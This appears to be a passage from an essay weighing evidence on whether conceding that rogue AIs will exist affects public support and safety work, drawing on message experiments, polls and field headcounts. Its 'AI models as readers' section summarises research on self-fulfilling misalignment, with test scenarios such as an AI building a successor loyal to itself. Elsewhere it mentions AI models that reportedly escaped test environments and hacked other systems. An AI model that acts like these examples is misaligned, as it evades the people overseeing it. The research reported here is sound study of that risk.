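Defenders of the concession say that candour earns trust, and experts made the same argument about COVID-19 vaccines. *Effect of Information about COVID-19 Vaccine Effectiveness and Side Effects* distinguishes several reasons they gave for openness: it may persuade people that the benefits outweigh the risks, it may protect public trust in science, and people may have a right to know. Only the first reason depends on openness leading more people to accept the vaccine.

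*Transparent Communication about Negative Features of COVID-19 Vaccines Decreases Acceptance but Increases Trust* (Petersen, Bor and colleagues, 2021) reports experiments in the United States and Denmark that compared vague, reassuring descriptions of a vaccine with open descriptions of either its good or its bad features. Openness about bad features made people less willing to accept the vaccine but more inclined to trust the health authorities. Vague reassurance didn't increase acceptance, and it lowered trust and made people more likely to believe conspiracy theories.

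The critics and the defenders of the concession could therefore both be right. Admitting that some AIs will escape might make a particular safety scheme look less effective, and so reduce support for it, while still making people trust the official who admitted it. That trust would matter most later, when something goes wrong and the official needs people to follow instructions. An experiment that ends after a single survey can measure the immediate loss of support but not this later benefit.

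The survey *The impact of nontransparent health communication during the COVID-19 pandemic* provides much weaker evidence for the same conclusion. Among 763 people who were hesitant about COVID-19 vaccines, almost 35 per cent said that communication from scientists and politicians had made them more sceptical of vaccines in general. About 61 per cent of that group, or roughly a fifth of everyone in the survey, felt that key information was missing, such as harms and uncertainties. People who already distrust a vaccine may blame the way officials talked about it, whether or not that was the real cause.

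The effects of trust also depend on who is trusted. A trusted health authority can organise a better response to an epidemic, but if people trust an AI company because it admitted that its models might escape, they may see less need for outside inspectors. The vaccine experiment therefore supports candour from governments and independent scientists more clearly than it supports candour from developers.

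### From personal risks to rogue AI

The biggest difference between the messages in these experiments and the concession is that most of the messages left the outcome open. A smoker who reads about lung cancer can still avoid it, and even the gloomy climate message described consequences without saying that all effort would fail. Researchers have good evidence on how people react to being told that a danger is serious, some evidence for being told that a remedy is unreliable, and very little for being told that a bad event is certain. The concession also presents the event as certain but partly controllable, which listeners might find harder to grasp than a plain warning or a plain prediction of doom.

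The experiments also measured mostly what people said they would do. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns* reviews 54 articles and finds generally favourable effects on attitudes and intentions. Only one study, by Sato and Takasaki, measured behaviour, and it found that adding a fear appeal to a flipchart made no difference to how many people had a tetanus vaccination. Researchers who study AI messages should expect the same problem, because it is much easier to support regulation in a survey than to vote for it.

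In about four-fifths of the samples for which Tannenbaum and colleagues recorded a delay, researchers also measured the outcome on the same day as the message. The 27 samples with a delay of more than two weeks showed effects at least as large as the average. This is mildly reassuring, but those samples came from different studies with different messages. None of this research shows how people react when they hear for years that AIs will escape and then see some escape.

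The participants also differed from the people who decide on AI safety. About half of the samples in Bigsby and Albarracín's meta-analysis consisted of people aged 18 to 22, and most of the samples concerned the participants' own health. The results are therefore most useful for judging public support, the first of the four levels of cooperation. They are a poor guide to how a company board would act if it worried about a competitor, or how a government would act if it suspected its rival of cheating.

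Experience with climate messages suggests there is reason to be somewhat wary of confident predictions about any of these audiences. Environmental agencies have widely promoted tools that tell people their carbon footprint, yet *Behavioral interventions motivate action to address climate change* reports that this feedback failed to change behaviour. In an experiment linked to the 63-country study, researchers asked academics and members of the public to predict how well each message would work in the United States. The academics predicted effects on belief and policy support better than the public did, but neither group accurately predicted the effects on tree planting.

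## Experiments with messages about AI

Experiments with messages about AI are newer and rarer than those about health or the climate. A useful one comes from the dissertation of Johanna, a master's student at Oxford, who summarised it on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site popular with people who worry about AI. She randomly divided 1,200 Americans into four groups. Three groups each read a different article, and the fourth read none. All the articles said that AI seemed to be advancing rapidly and that future systems might cause a catastrophe, either through misuse or by getting out of control. The fearful article covered only the risks, the hopeful one emphasised promising efforts to reduce them, and the mixed one moved from fear to hope.

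The fearful article raised people's sense of danger most, followed by the mixed article and then the hopeful one. In the control group, 2 per cent called the existential risk from AI (roughly, the risk of human extinction) "extremely high", as did 9 per cent of those who read the fearful article. If the groups were the same size, that is about 6 people compared with 27. The fearful article also cut the share who called the risk "extremely low" to a third of the control group's. It might have had a larger effect, but readers found it less credible.

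Johanna also asked about two policies. One was a federal agency that would regulate AI much as the Food and Drug Administration regulates medicines. All three articles raised support for the agency, and the differences among them were small enough to be due to chance. Average support was highest among readers of the hopeful article, apparently in part because they were more likely to think that regulation would work. The fearful article raised support the most for the other policy, a six-month pause on some AI development. People who felt afraid were more likely to favour the pause, and people who felt hopeful were less likely to.

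A speaker who adds a remedy to a warning may win at least as much support for regulation as one who only warns, but somewhat less support for a pause. That is a loss only if a pause is the right policy. Bilén and colleagues predict a similar pattern for climate change.

Johanna openly acknowledges several weaknesses in the study. It was her first of this kind, she tested too many things without firm hypotheses, and she found it hard to choose among statistical analyses. These problems make it easier to mistake a chance result for a real effect. As in the study of carbon removal, her explanations for the effects are also less certain than the effects themselves.

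A commenter from the Existential Risk Observatory, which campaigns to raise awareness of such risks, pointed out another problem, which is that there was only one article for each emotion, so some other difference between the articles could have produced the results. For instance, the hopeful article had a cheerful tone but also gave readers facts about work on the problem. This matters less for someone deciding how to word the concession, because adding a plan also means adding facts. A more serious problem is that the hopeful article presented prevention efforts as promising, whereas the concession implies that they will partly fail.

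In an experiment in May 2024, about 3,000 Americans read a short definition of AI, either alone or followed by a mock news article about its benefits or its risks. The article about risks covered everyday matters such as jobs, health care and education. On seven-point scales, it lowered support for developing AI by 0.67 and raised the importance people gave to federal regulation by 0.21. These readers evidently responded to bad news by wanting more control over the technology rather than by becoming resigned to it. But they also became somewhat more likely to think that science replaces old problems with new ones. That could be a problem for anyone who concedes that rogue AIs will exist and then proposes a plan that relies on scientists.

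### Jobs and children before extinction

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) looked for the messages most likely to make people act, for example by signing a petition or contacting their representative. It tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans in October 2025, with three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk.

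Each person answered 15 questions. Each question showed four randomly chosen messages, and the person picked the most and least compelling. Each message appeared about 3,500 times. Messages about jobs did best and those about children also did well, while existential risk came last overall. It was the worst or second-worst theme in most demographic groups, but ranked fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

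This suggests that the concession would be a poor basis for a mass movement, but it isn't evidence that the concession would do harm. The method compares messages only with each other, not with saying nothing. A person who would sign petitions about both extinction and children still has to choose between them. The ranking would look the same whether the last-placed theme motivated many people, motivated none, or put some off.

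Each theme had only three messages, so the wording of a single message can also affect a theme's average a lot. One odd line about an AI therapist lowered the average for mental health. Without that line, people picked the mental health messages as the best about as often as the worst. Wording might also have lowered the average for existential risk, although Trippenbach and colleagues found that a message's theme generally mattered more than its presentation.

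They offer three explanations for why existential risk did poorly: people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth, and respond weakly to dangers that nobody they know has experienced. They acknowledge that they borrowed these explanations from research on other subjects and haven't tested them on AI. The third may also have become outdated quickly, because in October 2025 few members of the public could have named an AI that had broken out of a test environment and hacked into someone else's computers.

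Trippenbach and colleagues advise campaigners to start with harms that people already recognise and turn the resulting anger into broad rules. For example, parents angry about chatbots and teenage suicides could demand a law requiring testing before release, independent audits and liability for developers, which would also help against rogue AIs. They accept that politicians may only set age limits for chatbots. If the strategy works, campaigners could get many of the domestic rules they want without mentioning rogue AI. A campaign about chatbots and children seems less likely to produce a shutdown plan or a treaty with China.

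In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested the charge that campaigners who talk about catastrophe draw attention away from present harms, a complaint Margaret Mitchell made about Hinton. The study had 10,800 participants, according to a post by Hoes quoted in *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes*. People who read about existential dangers remained concerned about bias, misinformation and job losses, and still gave those problems priority. In a University of Zurich press release, Hoes concludes that discussing long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of alertness to present ones.

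*Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes* goes further and recommends assuming that claims of distraction are false unless someone shows otherwise. That assumption seems too strong, because a person can worry about two things at once, but a ministry with ten AI specialists can't put all of them on both. Hoes and Gilardi's result also doesn't cover the distraction that critics of the concession fear most, a shift of attention from preventing rogue AIs to preparing for them, because both belong to the "existential" side of their comparison.

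### Saying that it will come soon

People who warn about AI often say the danger is close, as the insiders who spoke to Axios did. The political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang tested the effect of giving a date, though for job losses rather than rogue AI. They surveyed 2,440 US adults in March 2024, according to UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025). Three groups read that experts expected AI capable of replacing people in a wide range of professions to arrive in 2026, 2030 or 2060, with a different year for each group. A control group saw no date.

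Taken together, the three forecasts made people slightly more worried about losing work to technology, but support for retraining schemes or a universal basic income hardly changed. Only the group that read about 2060 was significantly more worried than the control group. Menon and Zhang suggest that people may have found the distant date more believable. But people told that the change was imminent did not differ significantly from those given a distant date, so the study does not show that later dates worry people more.

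Credibility limited the effect of the fearful article in the Oxford study too. Saying that rogue AIs "will exist" instead of "could exist" may therefore alarm people more but lose some of that added effect because the claim is less credible. The size of the loss depends on what the audience has already seen. A forecast of human-level AI by 2026 probably sounded less plausible in March 2024 than a forecast of further breakouts did in August 2026.

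The experiment also shows that people's belief in a danger can change without a matching change in their support for a policy. Retraining and a basic income help people who lose their jobs, so in the terms used here they are closer to preparedness than to prevention, and a nearer date should have made them seem more urgent. If the same is true of AI escapes, telling people that the first one is a year away may do little to raise support for emergency planning. But opinion may be easier to shift on how to shut down a data centre, which few people have views about, than on welfare, where most people's views are firm.

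### Two tests from 2026

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports how a Harvard audience's views changed after a talk about AI and extinction followed by a two-sided conversation. The median estimate of the probability of an existential catastrophe rose from 50 per cent to 70 per cent. Afterwards, 96 per cent of the audience agreed that the risk should be a global priority. People who knew less about the subject beforehand changed their estimates more.

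The question was about advanced AI "developed unimpeded", so someone could answer 70 per cent and still believe that impeding it would help. The near-unanimous support for making it a priority suggests that most of the audience did believe this. They became more pessimistic about the danger, apparently without becoming fatalistic. However, they had chosen to attend such an event, and a survey before and after can't separate the effect of the arguments from the wish to agree with the speaker.

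A small pilot in *Effective AI Outreach*, an earlier forum post, has a similar difficulty. After an average of three minutes with material on catastrophic AI risk, 79 per cent of people said they were more concerned and 80 per cent said they were more supportive of federal regulation. People who are asked whether they have changed their minds are likely to give the answer they think the researchers want.

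The closest thing so far to a test of the concession with a plan is a set of focus groups from the summer of 2026, described in Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026). Conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women listened to a script and turned a dial to show how they felt about it from moment to moment. The script began with current problems such as jobs and harm to children, moved on to catastrophic risks, and ended with six policies, including government testing of AI systems, compulsory incident reporting, a "kill switch" for use in a crisis and tighter export controls on chips.

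In the first round, in late July, the script's reason for worrying about catastrophe was that Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei had warned about it. Liberals found this fairly convincing and conservatives did not. For the second round, in August, Engagious replaced the three executives with a plain account of how an OpenAI model had escaped its test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Most participants had never heard of the incident, and many were horrified. Dangers that people had dismissed as conjecture in July now seemed plausible.

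This supports the earlier argument that a specific admission is more credible than a general one. It also fits the availability heuristic, the tendency to judge how likely something is by how easily examples come to mind. Trippenbach and colleagues had recommended using this heuristic for present-day harms. An escape that has already happened can evidently serve as an easily recalled example.

The story changed participants' beliefs more clearly than their policy preferences. In the first round, participants already supported all six policies, whether or not they worried about catastrophe. If that is typical, a politician could pass compulsory incident reporting without persuading anyone that rogue AIs are inevitable. More alarm might still make people care enough about the policies to vote based on them, which a dial test can't measure.

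Some liberal participants feared that companies would flout the rules or that the government would enforce them badly. "Who's regulating the regulators?" one woman asked. She doubted what fear researchers call response efficacy, even though she had not been told that prevention was bound to fail. Some conservative men worried that if the United States regulated itself, nothing would bind China. Most of those men favoured a binding international agreement, so at least in this small group, fear of a rival led to support for a treaty and not just for racing.

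Focus groups can show how people reason, but they are poor for measuring effects. Engagious had no control group, and it made other changes between the rounds. It replaced a weak argument that AI makes people dumber with one that AI is dehumanising, and it openly acknowledged that the risks sound like science fiction. Any of these changes could have helped. Every script also included policies, so the groups don't show how people would have reacted to the same story without a remedy. Participants heard that an AI had escaped, which is the breach claim, not that others will escape whatever anyone does.

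Some professional advice weighs against conceding that rogue AIs will exist. FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026), a guide for researchers and advocates, recommends moving away from narratives of "inevitable harms". It is mainly concerned with bias and the treatment of marginalised communities, which people can fix by designing AI differently. The institute's accompanying *Methods Supplement Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) describes a survey experiment on ways to define AI. The two best definitions helped people understand that AI detects patterns in data, and made them less inclined to think of it as sentient. Such definitions may reduce the science-fiction problem, but comparing them can't show how people react to hearing that harm is inevitable.

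*How Scientific Consensus Messaging Promotes Public Support* reports two experiments in which messages about scientific agreement on socially beneficial AI indirectly increased support for AI research. Hope played a larger part among people who thought scientists could work together effectively, and favourable beliefs about AI played a larger part among those who doubted it. Conceding that rogue AIs will exist might itself make people doubt scientists' ability to work together. If so, explaining what the plan does would probably help more than a hopeful ending, though this is a guess from research on much more cheerful messages.

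### AI models as readers

Unlike statements about smoking, public statements about rogue AI may also affect how AIs behave. In a stage called pretraining, developers train large language models to predict enormous amounts of text, much of it from the internet, including research papers, news reports and novels in which AIs deceive people and escape. Developers then usually give the model the role of an AI assistant. If most of the AIs in that text behave badly, the model may predict that an AI assistant would too, and act accordingly.

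This hypothesis is called self-fulfilling misalignment. If it is correct, Hinton's press conference could make what he warned about slightly more likely, even if everyone who heard him became more careful.

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested the hypothesis by training models from scratch. Each model had 6.9 billion parameters, or weights, which makes it small by current standards. They trained it on about 550 billion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. There were four versions:

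- The baseline model read ordinary web text, including whatever it contained about AI.
- The filtered model read the same kind of text after the researchers had removed most discussion of AI, along with unflattering portrayals of other intelligent non-human beings.
- The third model read ordinary text plus synthetic documents in which AIs misbehave, which made up about 1 per cent of the total.
- The fourth model read ordinary text plus a similar quantity of synthetic documents in which AIs behave well when the stakes are high.

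The researchers then gave each model thousands of short scenarios with two possible actions. In one, an AI has to design its successor and can make it loyal either to the developers' goals or to its own. Other AI models had written the synthetic documents to match the scenarios in one set of questions, which came from articles and similar sources. A second set, based on textbooks, had no matching documents, so it showed whether the lessons carried over to new situations. The models chose the misaligned action this often:

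| What the model read | Questions with matching documents | Questions without |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45% | 40% |
| Text with most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary text plus misbehaving AIs | 51% | 40% |
| Ordinary text plus well-behaved AIs | 9% | 6% |

The documents about misbehaving AIs made the model worse by 6 percentage points on the matching questions and had no effect on the others. The documents about well-behaved AIs improved it by 36 points on the matching questions and 34 on the others. Tice and colleagues describe both results as evidence that models adopt the behaviour described in such documents, but the documents about well-behaved AIs had a much larger effect.

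The two options appeared in random order, so a model that ignored their content would choose the misaligned action half the time. The baseline model chose it 45 per cent of the time, and the model trained on extra text about misbehaving AIs chose it 51 per cent of the time. The extra text therefore turned a weak preference for good behaviour on these questions into practically no preference either way.

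Filtering out ordinary discussion of AI cut misaligned choices by 14 and 18 points, which looks more worrying for people who write about rogue AI. But the filter removed nearly all such discussion, including neutral and friendly text, so the improvement can't be attributed entirely to removing gloomy predictions. Tice and colleagues also suspect that the filtered model didn't know about the situations in the test.

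### What later training did

Before releasing a pretrained model, companies train it further on examples of good answers and on people's preferences between answers. When Tice and colleagues did this with all four models, misaligned choices became less common in the ones that had started out with the most. The benefit of pretraining on text about well-behaved AIs survived this further training. With a standing instruction to be helpful, harmless and honest, the baseline model's rate of misaligned choices fell to 34 per cent, while the rate for the model pretrained on that text was 9 per cent.

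The harm from bad examples did not last. After the same further training, the model that had read extra documents about misbehaving AIs made fewer misaligned choices than the baseline. This may be because a model with a clearer idea of bad behaviour is easier to train out of it.

This reversal depended on timing. When the researchers added the bad documents only near the end of the original training, the model remained more misaligned than the baseline even after the further training. Good documents still worked when added late. Adding them only in about the last 1 per cent of training gave a final rate of 15.2 per cent, compared with 13.2 per cent when about ten times as many were spread throughout.

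These results come from a preprint that tested small models by having them pick answers in invented scenarios, which is very different from testing an agent that spends days inside a company's network. Tice and colleagues acknowledge that they measured inclinations rather than what a model could carry out. They trained each version only once because of the cost, so they can't estimate how much the figures would vary by chance. Their further training left out reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, which leading companies now use heavily. Its safety examples mostly concerned things like toxic requests rather than deception or seizing power, so training aimed at those behaviors might shrink the differences between the models.

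Training a model on a narrow set of unsafe examples can make it misbehave in many unrelated ways, and the documents about well-behaved AIs did not prevent this.

### Whether one more statement would matter

If a prominent scientist made the concession and a thousand newspapers each printed a 1,000-word article about it, the articles would add about 1.3 million tokens to the internet, at roughly 1.3 tokens per word. The researchers added about 5.5 billion tokens of text about misbehaviour, some 4,200 times as much, and this raised misaligned choices by 6 percentage points. If the effect were proportional, the thousand articles would raise them by 0.0014 of a percentage point. Commercial models are trained on far more text than these small ones were, which would dilute the articles further.

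The effect may not be proportional. Tice and colleagues leave open whether a fixed number of documents might be enough to influence a model, regardless of how much other text it is trained on. But their documents were much better suited to influencing a model than a news story is. They had thousands for each test question, describing what an AI did in a similar situation and why, whereas a report that Hinton expects more escapes gives a model very little to imitate.

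Each speaker's contribution could be negligible while the total still matters, as with one driver's share of carbon emissions. The improvement from filtering gives some reason to take this seriously. But developers can deal with it much better than speakers can, because they choose their models' training data. In this experiment, adding about 1 per cent more text outweighed everything the baseline model had learned about bad AIs, though it also lowered average scores on tests of general ability by 2 to 4 percentage points. Asking scientists to keep quiet about rogue AIs would do the public much more harm than that drop, and would do nothing about the decades of novels and films that already depict them.

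The useful documents discussed danger, and many described an AI that considers a harmful action and decides against it. A speaker who wants to be careful about this audience could therefore keep the warning and also describe how a trustworthy AI would behave in the same situation, which people might also like to hear.

### The missing comparison

A fairly simple experiment could test the concession directly. Researchers would randomly assign people to read either that some rogue AIs *could* exist despite efforts to prevent them or that some *will*. Half of each group would also read a plan for detecting and shutting down such systems, and a separate control group would read about something else. Everyone would then rate their support for slowing AI development and, separately, for emergency planning. Researchers would also need to ask whether people think effort makes any difference, because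 fatalism could rise even if support for policy stayed the same.

Some of the necessary survey questions already exist. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers asked people about loss of human control before and after having them read briefing packets. The packets varied in how human-like they made AI sound, but not in how certain they made loss of control sound. It would also be sensible to offer participants a tedious task that helps the cause, like the tree-planting task in the climate experiment.

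The experiment would have to be large. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of 5 percentage points between two groups on a yes-or-no question, researchers need about 1,600 people in each group. To have the same chance of detecting that a plan helps 5 points more after "will" than after "could", they need about 3,100 in each of the four main groups, or roughly 12,500 people in total. That is only a little more than Hoes and Gilardi's 10,800.

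Nobody appears to have run the most relevant experiment, which would tell people that some rogue AIs will exist despite efforts to prevent them, and give only some of those people a plan as well. Such a survey would not reach company boards or security officials, but it would replace a good deal of guesswork about the public.

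## Surveys and headcounts on pessimism and effort

Until someone runs that experiment, the nearest substitute is to check whether people who already expect the worst do less than others. This is weaker evidence than a randomised message test, because whatever made these people pessimistic may also have affected how much they do. But it concerns beliefs people really hold, rather than the effects of an article they have just read.

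### Climate fatalism in 48 countries

Mayer and Smith (2019), in *Unstoppable climate change?*, used two international surveys of more than 50,000 people in 48 countries to study whether people had changed their behaviour because of climate change and whether they would pay to address it. People who saw climate change as a danger were more likely to do these things, while people who thought it was unstoppable were less likely to. The belief that it was unstoppable also altered the link between seeing a danger and acting on it, which fits Mayer and Smith's suspicion that fatalism holds back even concerned people.

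The surveys offer some support to both critics and defenders of the concession. Believing that the danger is serious was associated with more effort, while believing that nothing can stop it was associated with less. Someone who hears that some AIs will escape may come to either belief. The study therefore shows what may happen when people mistake the concession for fatalism, but not how often they do.

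The surveys also can't show that fatalism came before the reluctance to act. A driver who doesn't want to pay more for petrol has a good reason to say that it's too late anyway, and in that case his reluctance produced the fatalism. Mayer and Smith advise communicators to present climate change as difficult but solvable, but that advice will work only if fatalism affects behaviour.

### What Americans expect from AI, and what they want

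Five US polls below cover both the danger from AI and what to do about it. The earliest is in *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), published by the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group. The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) reports a survey by the research firm Public First for Politico. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) covers a CBS and YouGov survey, and Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports the university's own. The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) covers the newest, by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC.

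| Poll | Date and sample | What people expected or feared | What they wanted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute | 29 September to 5 October 2025; 2,000 adults | 67% thought someone would develop superhuman AI; 23% thought something would prevent it | Nearly three-quarters backed slow, heavily regulated development; just under two-thirds backed an immediate pause until developers prove AI safe |
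| Public First for Politico | 13 to 15 September 2026; 2,064 adults | AI will "almost certainly" destroy humanity: 17%; significant risk: 20%; moderate risk: 26% | Pause AI development: 48%; continue: 31%; don't know: 22% |
| CBS and YouGov | 16 to 18 September 2026; 2,051 adults | Most worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people | Slow AI down; very few wanted to stop it completely |
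| Quinnipiac University Poll | Released 30 September 2026; US adults | 73% were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival | 86% backed compulsory independent safety standards, even if these slow development |
| AP-NORC | Published October 2026; US adults | 64% thought AI was developing "too fast" | About 8 in 10 called it extremely or very important that the government keep AI under human control |

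In the Quinnipiac poll, most people who were concerned about AI still supported regulating it. Since 73 per cent were concerned about human survival and 86 per cent backed safety standards, at least 59 per cent must have been in both groups, which is at least four in five of the concerned people. But people can be concerned that AI could threaten humanity without believing that it will.

In the Politico poll, the 17 per cent who thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity come closest to fatalism, though their belief is much gloomier than the concession. If they were less likely to want a pause than people who saw only a significant risk, that would be some evidence for the critics. We can't tell from the totals, because the 48 per cent who wanted a pause could include all of the 17 per cent or none of them. Cross-tabulating the two questions would be more useful than another national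 poll.

The three levels of risk add up to 63 per cent, so at least 15 per cent of adults saw a moderate risk or worse but did not choose a pause. Some of them may have thought a pause was pointless, and others may have been undecided or worried about China. Most people in the CBS survey wanted AI to slow down but also thought the United States had to develop it faster than China. A government probably could not deliver both without an agreement between the two countries.

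None of the policy questions in the table is about a treaty. The Future of Life Institute's pollsters did ask who should decide whether and how to develop advanced AI, and international scientific organisations were among the top choices.

That survey is the most relevant to claims about inevitability. Most respondents thought advanced AI was coming, and half thought expert-level AI (able to match skilled professionals at many tasks) would arrive with minimal safeguards. Respondents still wanted strong rules. The researchers also gave everyone a quiz on what AI can already do. Among the highest scorers, 86 per cent expected someone to develop expert-level AI, compared with 59 per cent of the lowest scorers, and the highest scorers more strongly favoured strict regulation.

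The quiz makes this result look better for candour than it is, because people earned points for saying that AI can already deceive humans and act to prevent its own shutdown. A high score therefore partly measured how dangerous people thought AI was, and people who think AI is dangerous are likely to want more regulation. But when people rated their own knowledge, 46 per cent of those who claimed advanced or expert knowledge supported unrestricted development. So did 52 per cent of the people who worked in AI or machine learning. Their restraint matters most, though there must have been few of them in a sample of 2,000.

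Polls can also miss resignation because pollsters don't ask about it. Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver, brought up the film *Terminator* to the Associated Press, then said he could do nothing to control AI and that it would keep evolving. He could easily tell a pollster that the government should keep AI under human control and still never write to his senator about it.

### Before and after July 2026

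The breakouts that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in July evidently didn't change many minds about whether AI would do more harm than good in people's day-to-day lives. Quinnipiac asked that question before and after the disclosures. In March, 55 per cent expected more harm, well up on the previous year, according to Bloomberg's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026). In September, 53 per cent did. The question may not capture fear of rogue AIs, since a person can be terrified of them and still find a chatbot useful at work.

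Two other polls gave almost identical figures, but these could hide a real change in either direction because many more people were unsure in one poll than in the other. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) gives a figure of 63 per cent for February, compared with AP-NORC's 64 per cent in the autumn. In Pew's survey, 16 per cent of people said they weren't sure, while nearly everyone in AP-NORC's gave an opinion. If we leave out the unsure, Pew's figure rises to 75 per cent.

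The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* topline report (2026) provides the best baseline because its researchers went back to the same people. They interviewed 1,330 adults in February and March and 1,320 in June and July, including 1,241 who took part both times. The share who thought the government had done too little to regulate AI went from 65 to 68 per cent, which could easily be chance. Opposition to new data centres nearby rose from 49 to 61 per cent over the same period, so the survey could detect a real shift. The second round ended on 19 July, too early to show how people reacted to the breakouts. A third round with the same people could show that.

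Support for regulation was high well before then. AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports that voters in a June 2026 poll by an advocacy group chose mandatory safety standards over every alternative offered. With so many people already in favour, the concession can't add much support, and the larger risk is that it might reduce it. The September polls show no sign of a collapse in support, but they can't rule out a drop of a few points.

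Political division may be a bigger danger to cooperation than fatalism. In 2023, 42 per cent of liberals and 45 per cent of conservatives were concerned about AI causing the end of humanity, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*. By 2026, the figures were 61 and 44 per cent. Scientists and company heads issued warnings during those three years, but liberals' concern may have grown for many other reasons, including the president's opposition to slowing AI down.

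Temperament probably plays a part too. *Most Americans don't fear an AI apocalypse, according to new research* (Hedrih, 2026) describes a survey of 402 US residents by Rose Guingrich and Michael Graziano. Most participants disagreed with statements such as "I worry that AI will take over the world". The survey took place in June 2023, so the headline is badly out of date, but the finding that lonelier or more neurotic people took a darker view of AI's effects may have aged better. If such people are also less likely to campaign or join organisations, pessimists will do less on average even if their pessimism has no effect on their effort.

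### "Death with Dignity"

Critics of gloomy messages worry about researchers at least as much as about voters, because a discouraged alignment researcher is hard to replace. The AI safety community argued about this in 2022, after Yudkowsky published a post announcing a new MIRI strategy called "Death with Dignity".

According to *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, a reply on the same forum, he claims that humanity is very likely doomed because alignment is extremely hard and nobody has a strategy that could plausibly work. He also claims that the right thing to do is to maximise the log odds of survival by adopting the mindset of "dying with dignity". His post came out on April Fools' Day with a joke title, but the argument was serious.

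The odds of survival are the chance of surviving divided by the chance of not surviving, and log odds are the logarithm of that ratio. On this scale, raising the chance of survival from 1 to 2 per cent counts about as much as raising it from 50 to 67 per cent, because both roughly double the odds. Log odds go up whenever the probability does, so using them doesn't change which action is best. They are mainly a way of staying motivated, because they make a small improvement in a desperate situation look as worthwhile as a larger one would to someone with better prospects.

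It had the opposite effect on some readers. The writer who replied found the framing "demotivating and depressing", though he recognised that other people's minds work differently. He preferred to think like a card player who is losing, works out which cards could still save the game, and plays as though they will come. He objected only to the framing, and was willing to assume that Yudkowsky was right about the odds. Another reader said the post had brought them to tears, and asked for guidance on coping with the idea that humanity is doomed.

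Yudkowsky denied that he was telling anyone to give up, since giving up would not improve the odds. He argued that people who can't bear a low chance of success start to assume whatever would make their plans work, and then do research that would help only in an imaginary world. Planning around the cases where success is still possible, or "playing to one's outs", carries this risk if a researcher makes several hopeful assumptions at once. A project that helps only if three independent assumptions all hold, each with a 20 per cent chance, has less than a 1 per cent chance of helping.

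*MIRI's "Death with Dignity" in 60 seconds* gives a sympathetic reading of the phrase. People who care about survival but think nothing they do has a decent chance of securing it will often do nothing. They may lie in bed depressed, or spend a tech company salary on short-term pleasures. Aiming for dignity gives them a goal they can achieve today. Yudkowsky's defenders and critics thus agreed that despair stops people working, but disagreed about whether the phrase would relieve despair or deepen it. It may have relieved despair in some readers and deepened it in others.

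Nobody seems to have followed AI safety researchers through these years to see whether their morale fell or whether the gloomiest ones left. MIRI's own behaviour is suggestive, though. MIRI (2024) announced that policy and communications would probably be a higher priority than research. That is a loss for anyone who thinks technical alignment research is the best form of prevention. But MIRI kept trying to prevent rogue AIs by calling for a halt to AI development, so at least in this case, extreme pessimism about one remedy went with more effort on another.

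### How many people work on AI safety

In *AI safety field growth analysis 2025*, McAleese estimated that about 600 people worked full-time on technical AI safety in 2025 and about 500 on non-technical work such as policy and advocacy, up from 300 and 100 in 2022. The total rose from 400 to 1,100 in three years, or about 40 per cent a year. Over the same period, the field's best-known pessimist was saying publicly that it would probably fail.

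The growth was probably slower than that. McAleese included more organisations the second time, so some of the people counted as new were already there in 2022. His newer data give growth rates of about 21 per cent a year for technical staff and 30 per cent for the rest. Applied backwards from 2025, these rates imply about 570 people in 2022 and total growth of about 25 per cent a year. That growth rate may be too low, because his method assumes that every organisation had its present staff from the year it started. The true rate could well lie between 25 per cent and the earlier estimate.

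The size of the field is also uncertain. McAleese looked at team pages, LinkedIn profiles and published work, then made what he calls an intuitive guess for each organisation. One commenter noticed that he kept revising his figures for past years upwards, and inferred that he might be undercounting the present by 50 to 100 per cent. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*, estimated more loosely that the people working to make AI safe might fit on a single transatlantic flight.

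Whatever the exact number, the field did not collapse. But this doesn't rule out that pessimistic messages discouraged people, because so much else changed at the same time. ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, AI became far more capable, newspapers began to cover its dangers regularly, and more money became available for safety work. Any of these could have brought people in faster than pessimism drove them away. If pessimism put off one in five of the people who would otherwise have joined, the field would have gained 700 people instead of 875, and it would still have grown steadily.

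AI development also grew, perhaps faster. Another commenter on McAleese's post pointed out that OpenAI had grown from about 300 employees in 2021 to about 3,000, and guessed that the field building more capable AI was growing by 30 to 40 per cent a year. If so, technical safety researchers were becoming a smaller share of people working on AI even as their numbers doubled.

The share of technical staff within AI safety also fell, from three-quarters of McAleese's 2022 total to a little over half of his 2025 total. This could be because researchers lost faith in technical solutions and moved into policy, as MIRI did, or because governments became more interested in AI and policy groups hired people to talk to them.

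Headcounts leave out people who gave up and students who chose another career after reading a despairing post. They may also miss a fall in the number of people who want to join the field. By one estimate, many AI safety research fellowships accept fewer than 3 per cent of applicants. A programme with 1,000 applicants for 30 places could lose half its applicants to despair and still fill every place, although some of the best might be among those it lost.

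### Why pessimists can look hard-working

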